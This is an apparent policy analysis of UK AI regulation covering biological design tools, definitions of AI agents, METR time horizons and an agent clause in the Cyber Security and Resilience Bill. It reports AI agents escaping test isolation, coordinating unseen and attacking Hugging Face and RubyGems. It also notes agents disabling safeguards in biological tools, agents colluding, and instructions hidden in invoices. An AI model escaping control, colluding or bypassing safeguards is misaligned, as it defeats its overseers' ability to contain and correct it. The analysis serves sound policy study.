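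The researchers made none of the molecules. They relied on the software's predictions of toxicity, some of which may well be wrong. A chemist would still need the ingredients, many of which governments control, and a way to make the substance. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the design stage than about the risk of an attack. But it shows that a small company can own a tool with a dangerous ability without meaning to build one. The company had thought of its software as a way to find medicines, and any regulator presumably would have too.

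The software was probably not a foundation model, since its developers built it for one purpose. If so, the government's main example of dangerous narrow AI does not meet the government's definition of highly capable narrow AI.

### Scoring the tools

A single experiment does not show how common such abilities are. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to measure this in biology with a Global Risk Index, which Zakaria (2026) summarises in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The researchers divided the field into eight kinds of tool, including tools for protein engineering, genome design, vaccine design and automating experiments. They found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail.

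They scored each of the 57 on two things. One was how far its capabilities would be relevant to misuse. The other was its maturity and availability, since a tool that works reliably and that anyone can download is a bigger concern than a prototype. They then combined the scores into a single rating:

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
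| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Over 60 per cent of the 13 red tools are open source. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several of them can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

The figure of 23 per cent covers only the 57 tools, which the researchers chose because they were advanced, so the share of red tools among all 1,131 is likely to be much lower. Zakaria presents the index as a way to decide which tools need deeper assessment, and a red rating does not mean that anyone has shown that the tool can help make a weapon. Availability also counts towards the score, which partly explains the large share of open tools among the red ones.

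Outsiders cannot easily check the ratings either. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues) notes that the index does not disclose which 57 tools it covers. There is a good reason not to publish a list of the most dangerous software, but without one a university cannot look up whether its own tool is included.

Assessments of the field also go out of date quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on the subject was at an early stage, often speculative, and sometimes used weak or opaque methods. It concluded from the available literature that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used genome models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people,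 and designing one that does would be much harder. Still, there is now more evidence against such a sceptical conclusion than there was in 2024.

More recent warnings rest partly on judgement. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise in which AI and biology contributed to a fictional pandemic. The technical and counter-terrorism experts who took part found the scenario plausible and deeply concerning. The exercise is useful for planning, but the experts' view that the scenario is plausible is only weak evidence of how likely it is.

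Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the study, so any fixed list would soon miss important ones. RAND is building an observatory to track new tools continuously. It will include a calculator for developers to assess their own models' risk, although a good result will not certify that a model is safe.

### Why general compute thresholds miss these models

A protein model learns about one kind of molecule from one kind of data, so it can perform well with much less training than a language model, which has to learn grammar, history, programming and much else. Zakaria notes that developers can build many biological tools with modest compute and open datasets, and that controls on advanced chips therefore have little effect on these tools.

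Evo 2, which its developers described in *Nature* in March 2026, is a large model by the standards of biology. Its biggest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. By the usual formula, its training compute was:

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a fortieth of California's threshold for frontier models. A smaller model would fall far below both. For example, a hypothetical protein model with one billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, would need 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight chips that each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second could train it in 11 days, at a cost many university departments could afford.

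For this reason, the United States once set a lower reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 put it at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold of 10²⁶. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Threshold | Evo 2 (2.2 × 10²⁴) | Invented protein model (3 × 10²¹) |
|---|---|---|
| California, frontier models (10²⁶) | Below | Below |
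| EU, systemic risk (10²⁵) | Below | Below |
| Former US threshold for biological models (10²³) | Above | Below |

A separate threshold is better than lowering the general one, because a general threshold low enough to cover the hypothetical protein model would also cover hundreds of harmless chatbots and image generators. But even the American figure would not have covered that model, and no obvious number separates dangerous biological models from safe ones.

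The word "primarily" caused another problem, because only the higher threshold would apply to a model trained on a mixture of text and DNA in which DNA made up a tenth of the data. If the training run took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the biological part would account for 5 × 10²⁴, more than twice the compute of Evo 2, yet the company would not have had to report the model.

Compute also does not show which organisms a model has learned about. Two genome models of the same size may differ greatly if one developer left the viruses that infect people out of the training data. This filtering is a sensible precaution, but Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that users may be able to recover some of the missing ability by training the model further. A threshold based on data and capability would fit biological models better than one based on compute, but officials would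 need biologists' help to apply it.

### Screening DNA instead of software

The UK has so far relied on a control at a later stage, the screening of synthetic DNA. Most people who want to turn a digital design into biology order the DNA from a company that builds it to a given sequence. In its 2024 response, the government made screening a priority for that year, and the science department published its guidance in October.

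DSIT asks suppliers to check both the customer and the order. A supplier should record the customer's name, address and purpose, and at least one further piece of evidence, such as a list of publications, and ask for an update at least every 18 months. It should compare sequences of 50 letters or more with those known to contribute to disease or toxicity in regulated organisms. If it finds a match, it should confirm that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order, and report the order to the police if suspicions remain. Companies that sell desktop machines for making DNA should check who buys them and build screening into the machines.

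Screening avoids most of the difficulties with the three categories. The supplier does not need to know whether a narrow model, a chatbot or a person designed the sequence, and nobody has to define a foundation model. Screening also works for tools that developers have already released openly in other countries, which a duty on British developers would not cover.

However, the guidance is not law, so a customer whose order one supplier rejects might find another that does not check. In a written answer to Parliament, *Genetics*, Vallance (2026) called the guidance voluntary and said the science department was monitoring uptake. The department has also commissioned RAND Europe to survey how far British users and suppliers have adopted screening.

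Screening also works best on dangers that scientists already know. The guidance defines a sequence of concern by its match to regulated organisms and toxins, but design models are meant to produce sequences that don't exist in nature. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening tools can detect some sequences that AI has reworked, though the tools will need constant adaptation. DNA screening does not address toxic chemicals like those that Urbina and colleagues' software generated.

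Compulsory screening would help with the first of these weaknesses, patchy uptake. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a UK-focused analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That figure must depend heavily on an estimate of how likely a rare disaster is, so it is better evidence that screening is cheap than of the exact return. According to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), ministers were considering legislation in August, and one option was to add screening to existing laws.

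A law on DNA orders would be an example of the "different set of interventions" anticipated in paragraph 67, but it would regulate the supplier of the material and place no new duties on the developer of the narrow model. Developers could help by limiting access to their riskiest tools, for example through licences or trusted-user programmes. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine strategies for different actors, which suggests that few people in the field expect any one control to be enough.

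### Do general-purpose models make the category obsolete?

It is becoming less realistic to treat a biological tool, as the discussion above does, as a separate thing that a specialist chooses to use. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop general-purpose models, cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which AI agents built on language models could already choose and operate several biological tools, at least in their initial steps. A user who could not have installed the software, prepared the data or understood the result may now be able to ask an agent for help with all of this in plain English.

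General-purpose models can also become narrow ones, or help to build them. In 2025, researchers adapted Gemma, Google's family of open language models, to study cells, and the resulting model's output suggested a new line of research on cancer treatment. The Forum expects that agents may be able to recreate parts of a restricted tool from published papers, or help non-experts assemble new tools, which would make restricting access to the original less effective. The Forum also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a biological tool will not be enough on their own, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

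Zakaria concludes that biological design tools, biological foundation models and general AI are becoming harder to tell apart, and that fixed categories miss risks at the boundaries between them. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly attributes the risk to a combination of leading AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing. A regulator that tested a chatbot and a protein model separately might find each acceptable and never test them together.

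The best experimental evidence on general-purpose models is less dramatic. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading language models without the companies' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

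The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The language models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 per cent of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The models' users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect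 could therefore be anything from a small hindrance to a considerable help.

The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the main outcome. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but far fewer people succeeded, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 had made dangerous biology easy for novices, but it does not prove that chatbots give them no help.

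The most telling result for the question of categories comes from the task of assembling pieces of DNA. Participants needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend the right fragments, and the models often got them wrong. General-purpose models in mid-2025 were not good at this specialist work. But the participants did not have specialist biological AI tools, or agents to run them. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems that make fewer such errors because they were trained on genomic data, and they warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. The trial therefore cannot show what a novice could do with a leading model of late 2026 that operates narrow tools.

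Agents' use of narrow tools is evidence that these tools still do some things better than a general-purpose model can alone. Narrow AI is therefore still a useful category for describing components and their developers. It is much less useful for sorting finished systems, because the same protein model may be a research tool in one laboratory and part of a general-purpose assistant in another.

How much the narrow category matters depends on who might misuse the technology. A novice needs someone or something to explain which tool to use and how, so duties on general-purpose developers could address much of that risk if they must test their models with good biological tools attached. An expert in a well-equipped laboratory can run the protein model without help. A law covering only general-purpose developers would do little to reduce that risk, and so would voluntary screening if the laboratory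 can make its own DNA.

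## What makes an AI system an agent

A chatbot that explains how to use a protein-design tool and an agent that installs and runs the tool may use the same model. They differ in how much they do without a person directing each step. This is a matter of degree, and researchers disagree about how to define and measure it. A law would cover different companies depending on which definition it used.

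*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of criteria and tests, quotes definitions from two leading developers. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A program might open every invoice in a folder, have a language model read the total, and enter it in a ledger. This program fits OpenAI's description because it does the job independently, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's because a programmer fixed the sequence of steps in advance.

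### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science. All seven involve autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (having an effect on the surroundings) and the pursuit of goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel added generality, which only some of the definitions mention, and divided each of the four dimensions into levels from 0 to 5.

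Efficacy depends on both how much a system can change and where it acts. A limited effect counts as level 1 in a simulation, level 2 if a person has to carry it out, and level 3 if the system itself acts on physical objects. The efficacy column below gives one example for each level.

| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Observes only | No goal | No task |
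| 1 | One automated task | Limited effect in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One specialised task |
| 2 | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | Limited effect through people | One goal, through a complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
| 3 | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | Substantial effect through people | Several subgoals, pursued directly | Several different fields |
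| 4 | All tasks in certain circumstances | Substantial physical effect | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most fields of human thought |
| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Comprehensive physical control | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | Every human cognitive task |

Each dimension affects a different regulatory decision. Autonomy affects how closely people need to watch a system, and efficacy affects how much harm it could do. Goal complexity determines how hard it is to check the system's work. An evaluator can compare a system's summary of a document with a human one, but has no reference answer for a plan that balances several aims over many months. Generality affects whether a sector regulator can oversee the system alone.

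Kasirzadeh and Gabriel applied the scales to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A rule based on autonomy alone would treat AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alike, although AlphaGo can only affect a game of Go. Even the plain chatbot scores above zero on every dimension, so the scales have no natural point at which a system becomes an agent, and legislators would have to choose one.

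The efficacy scale is also a poor fit for business software. Its three environments are simulated, physical, and "mediated", where a person turns the system's output into action. An agent that transfers money from a bank account acts without a person's help, but it doesn't touch a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3 because it works mainly through people and can sometimes act more directly through other software. A law for commercial agents would need to deal with live digital systems separately, because most of these agents work there.

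### Autonomy as an ability or a design choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, measure autonomy by the role left to the user. They imagine an agent with a fixed model, a fixed set of tools and one task, which is to research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The same agent can work at any of five levels:

1. The user is an operator, who plans and leads the research. The agent helps on request, for example by suggesting search terms.
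2. The user is a collaborator. They divide the work between them, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. The user is a consultant. The agent leads and asks for preferences or expert advice.
4. The user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
5. The user is an observer, who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

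In this scheme, the designer decides how much autonomy an agent has, and even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity to act without direction, and Lassiter and Bent classify their scale as one of task performance.

The choice between the two approaches would affect who is regulated. A law covering systems that are able to work alone would still apply if a company added an approval button, but a law covering only systems that do work alone would not. The second law would reward companies for keeping people involved, but it would also reward companies whose users approve everything without reading it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can make money by itself may be no riskier than one that needs a single click of approval first.

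Their proposed test does not fully separate design from ability either. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds increasing human help until the agent succeeds often enough. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed. An incompetent agent and a carefully restrained one might both need a lot of help and so be assigned a low level, although only the restrained one is safe to leave connected to a company's files.

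Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A program that runs calculations in the background without supervision is highly autonomous but can do very little, while an agent with dozens of tools that keeps asking for instructions has more agency and less autonomy. The UK's glossary definition of AI agents emphasises autonomy, but the tools an agent can use may matter more for a safety law.

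Lassiter and Bent compare other scales that would move the threshold for calling a system an agent further. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) scale has four levels, depending on whether a person takes every action, approves each action, can stop an action, or has no part in it. In their scale, Morris and colleagues use the word "agent" only for fully autonomous AI. A law that followed this usage would cover almost nobody, since most products now sold as agents still involve a person at some point.

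Lassiter and Bent's framework has five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (keeping memory, context and intent consistent). They treat these as matters of degree. Their public compendium lists tests and metrics for them, such as how often a supervisor has to step in. If Parliament instead made learning a condition for counting as an agent, a company could avoid the law by selling an agent that never changes after release, however much damage it could do.

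Some companies may adopt a scale before any legislature does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and requires stricter controls at higher levels. The scheme is for agents that organisations build for their own use.

### One model in three settings

Suppose a garden-supplies wholesaler uses a leading language model to handle invoices. An AI company trained the model, and a small software firm built the invoice product around it.

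At first, a finance clerk at a wholesaler pastes each invoice into a chat window and asks whether it looks right. The model answers, and the clerk makes the payment. The wholesaler then buys a version with tools, which opens emails, matches invoices to orders and prepares payments, but waits for the clerk to approve each step. A few months later, the wholesaler switches on unattended mode. The system now has its own login for the company's email and bank account, and works through the night.

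Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but has different bank details, and the model does not detect the change in any of the three versions. In the chat window, the clerk may spot it while typing in the account number. In the approval version, the clerk sees the payment, but it may be the 200th of the afternoon. In unattended mode, nobody sees the payment until the money has gone.

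The table shows the levels that seem to fit each setting.

| Scale | Answers questions | Clerk approves each step | Runs overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Feng and colleagues, user's role | Operator | Operator to consultant, depending on who plans | Approver or observer |
| OECD, as listed by Lassiter and Bent | Person acts | Person approves | Person can stop it, or has no part |

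The approval version is no more autonomous than the chat window on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, but it is one level higher on the OECD's. A threshold just above the lowest OECD level would therefore bring the approval version under regulation, but a threshold at level 3 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale would not.

For the purposes of a law, agency is best treated as a property of the deployment, because the same model scores differently across the three settings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that a system's profile can change with its tools, memory and deployment even when the underlying model does not, and they recommend regular reassessment of each deployment. The model still contributes a lot, since a system that cannot plan can do little with a login. But the software firm decides what the system can do, and the wholesaler decides what it may do with the company's money.

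Responsibility should then be divided according to what each party controls. Only the AI company can train the model to stop on command, or to ignore instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. The software firm controls the approval screen, the logs and the off-switch. The wholesaler chooses which accounts to connect and how much the system can spend.

Each of the three could blame the other two. The main duty should probably fall on the software firm, which chose to offer an unattended mode and set its defaults. The 2024 response has no separate term for such a firm, which is both a developer and a deployer under the glossary, so a bill would need one. The bill would also have to define the role by what a company does, because an AI company that sells a finished agent directly is its own integrator, and so is a wholesaler whose IT manager connects a downloaded model to the bank.

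Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that would fit this division. An outside body, such as AISI, would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. This requirement is sensible for an agent that runs a power station, but a software firm with 500 customers, each with a different bank and accounting package, might need hundreds of renewals.

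### Measuring "long timeframes"

The best-known measure that could quantify the "long timeframes" in Box 1 comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper on the method, defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate.

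METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their successful times to estimate how long each task takes. It then gives a model some tools, runs it several times on each task, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The horizon for 80 per cent success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is about 70 minutes. A law that required "competent" work would have to specify the success rate, because in this example requiring 80 rather than 50 per cent shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten.

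| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

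The first five values come from a table that METR (2026) published in January. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones. A 20 per cent reduction would lower Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256. The Opus 4.6 value is already corrected and comes from a later METR (2026) analysis. The Mythos figure comes from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

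If Parliament had defined a long task in February 2024 as one that takes a skilled person an hour, the threshold would have seemed safely high, at 17 times GPT-4's horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a year later, and by August 2025 the law would have covered GPT-5, the model behind a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. Opus 4.5 would have reached a four-hour threshold, and two years after the response, Opus 4.6 would have reached an eight-hour one.

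The horizons are also too uncertain for a precise legal limit. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so its developer could have disputed a four-hour limit in court. Without METR's public tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would put it back under an eight-hour limit. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

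Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two, so raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. A limit of 10 or 20 minutes would therefore have separated models that differed very little.

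Critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that they are contrived and that the sample of people is small and biased. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on messy everyday projects. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that the people it times know less about the work than an experienced employee would. These are good reasons not to treat a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an engineer's work. They matter less for a law concerned with cyber-attacks, because attackers may want to automate exactly this kind of well-defined task with a clear test of success.

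METR has started to address the criticism with an update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. An agent can therefore be competent at long programming tasks but not at work that depends on judgement.

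Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would not distinguish between the wholesaler's three settings, because it measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the system runs alone. METR would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the overnight system, the most autonomous of the three, processes 300 invoices that would each take the clerk five minutes, it does 25 hours of the clerk's work. The task is still five minutes long, so by this measure the system does not work over a long timeframe.

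### Whether agents need their own category

The case for a separate category depends on problems that arise when a system acts, whatever its time horizon. One is attribution. If the overnight system used the clerk's login, the bank's records would show that the clerk paid the fraudster. Giving the system its own login solves this only if the bank can identify the company responsible for the system.

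Approval has to come before an action, so someone must decide which actions need it. If a clerk spent ten seconds checking each of 300 payments, the work would take 50 minutes and might achieve very little. Requiring approval only for new bank details or large sums would take less time and probably stop more fraud.

The wholesaler also needs to be able to interrupt the system without making things worse. If someone switches the system off after the bank has sent a payment but before the system has recorded it, the system may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. A chatbot doesn't have this problem, because closing the window leaves nothing half done.

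Other difficulties arise when agents deal with each other. If the supplier also has an agent, the two agents might agree prices that neither company would have accepted. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention coordination failures, harmful competition and collusion as risks. Feng and colleagues warn that a group of fully autonomous agents may communicate so little that people struggle to steer or audit it. Testing each agent alone could miss these problems.

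The main argument against a separate category for agentic AI is that leading general-purpose models now come with tools. By mid-2025, OpenAI had released Operator, Google had released Deep Research, and Anthropic had given Claude the ability to control a computer. For these companies, "general-purpose" and "agentic" describe the same models, and a second set of duties would add paperwork without covering any new developers. It could also encourage a developer to sell its model without tools and leave the riskier step of adding them to smaller firms. A law on general-purpose AI could instead require developers to test their models with tools attached.

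This objection is convincing when applied to developers, but not to everyone else. The small software firm built the unattended mode but trained no model, so duties on general-purpose developers would not apply to it. Some agents, such as the Waymo car, are not general-purpose. All four problems can arise with a mediocre model, so Box 1 is right not to require agents to be highly capable.

Without a capability threshold, however, the category could cover every small business that automates its inbox. The law could limit this by basing coverage on an agent's permissions, which are easier to check than its autonomy or time horizon. An agent that can only read files, or that needs approval to spend more than £50, could be exempt however capable its model is. One with unrestricted access to a company's bank account would be covered even if its model were only as capable as GPT-4.

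## AI agents in UK law and regulation

In February 2024, the UK government described agentic AI as "emerging". By November 2026, the House of Lords had added a clause on AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the computer systems behind essential services such as hospitals and electricity. The clause would help the government find out what went wrong after an agent caused an incident, but it does not set general rules for building or selling agents. Most businesses that use agents are mainly subject to older laws, enforced by the regulators for data protection, consumer protection and finance.

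### Agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that around 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged 70,000 messages and files unnoticed over several days, and that 700 of the agents carried out the attack. Anthropic then checked its own agents and found comparable incidents. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of shared software, that independent researchers later linked to OpenAI agents. It also reports attempted attacks on government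 websites in Australia and the United States.

### How agents reached the Bill

Ministers introduced the Bill in November 2025 to update the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems. A minister said in a parliamentary debate reproduced by Westminster Brief that the regulations apply to energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers. The Bill would add data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. It would not cover supermarkets, even if they used AI agents.

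The first draft set no standards for AI, which some critics saw as a missed opportunity. Members of both Houses then proposed amendments that described the technology in quite different ways.

In February 2026, Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, moved an amendment on incident reporting (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It referred to new kinds of failure involving "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning", including failures whose effects had been "mitigated or prevented". The 2023 white paper had described AI in general by two traits, autonomy and adaptivity, so Spencer's wording would have covered much more than agents.

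In May, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch", an emergency power for ministers to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, but they could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. The proposal, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), refers to cyber-attacks by "autonomous AI systems" and to systems that can "escape human oversight". Eleven MPs supported it, but the government did not.

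UK Parliament's timetable for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the Commons passed the Bill on 16 June, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the Lords committee stage began on 1 September. Peers could therefore cite the attack in committee. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the Bill's list of relevant digital services, which already included search engines. According to their explanatory note, published by UK Parliament, the amendment was meant to find out whether the definition covered generative AI models, including agents. Had it been adopted, AI companies could have had direct duties to secure their services and report incidents. Lord Tarassenko sought statutory powers for AISI, and Mondaq connects his reasons to the summer's attacks.

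Lord Clement-Jones also revived the proposal for a kill switch. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling the switch a "vital safety net". The government rejected the proposal, arguing that Britain cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere.

That reply is convincing for a model that runs in another country, but not for an agent running in a British data centre, which ministers could at least disconnect. A better argument against the switch, made in a TechRadar article by a software executive, is that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, and shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. Being able to revoke one agent's passwords and network access would be more useful in most cases, although somebody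 would have to know what that agent can reach.

### The minister's speech and the amendment

In a speech on 12 October 2026 at Base One, Imperial College London's science and technology incubator, AI minister Kanishka Narayan warned that failures and malicious use could become far more serious as AI systems act more autonomously (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). He also wanted more done about unauthorised activity by agents (Collins, *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, 2026).

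In the accompanying announcement, the government was cautious about new law. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), it would "explore" strengthening parts of the Bill, with protecting hospitals and utilities as a priority. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises on and responds to cyber-attacks, were already considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. Officials would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) described the legislative part as "tweaks".

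The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. The Bill had by then reached report stage in the Lords, usually the last stage at which peers make substantial changes. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was intended to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring.

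### What the clause would do

The Lords agreed to add a clause on AI agents. *Cyber security*, an LBC article by Jack Miller, chief technology officer of the AI security company HelmGuard, explains that the clause gives officials the power to collect information after an incident, but only if the cause was a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller wrote the article after the Commons debated the clause in November.

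The Bill uses "incident" fairly broadly. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), organisations would have to report significant incidents affecting the security of their systems even if no service had been disrupted.

The clause's scope also depends on what counts as an agent, and neither definition in the 2024 response would work well for it. The competence condition in Box 1 could exclude the badly behaved agents the clause is meant to cover. The glossary's autonomy condition might leave out a system that asks a person to approve every step, even if that person no longer reads the requests. Oversight can fail in both kinds of system, so a definition based on the ability to take actions through other software would suit the clause better than one based on competence or autonomy.

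"Loss" is the hardest word to apply. Miller objects that "you can't lose oversight you never had", and thinks most companies have no idea what their agents are doing. A company that reviewed its agent's work every day until the review system failed has clearly lost oversight, but one that connected an agent to its files and never checked it could argue that it lost nothing. A court might well reject this argument, because the agent stopped following the company's instructions, which is a loss of control whether or not anyone was watching. It would still be simpler for the clause to refer to an absence of oversight as well as a loss.

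The trigger also seems to leave out most deliberate attacks, because a criminal who directs an agent to break into a hospital has not lost control of it. The hospital would have to report the attack under the Bill's ordinary rules, but the power concerning agents might not apply. Deliberate attacks may be more common than loss of control. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

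Accounts differ on what officials could demand. Miller describes a power to gather information. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much wider power to inspect AI companies and their products, order developers to run tests, and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Testing a model is one way to learn why an agent misbehaved, so both may be describing the same power, but for a developer, a request for existing logs is very different from an order to run new tests. Neither writer is neutral, since Smith opposes the clause and Miller sells the kind of monitoring he recommends.

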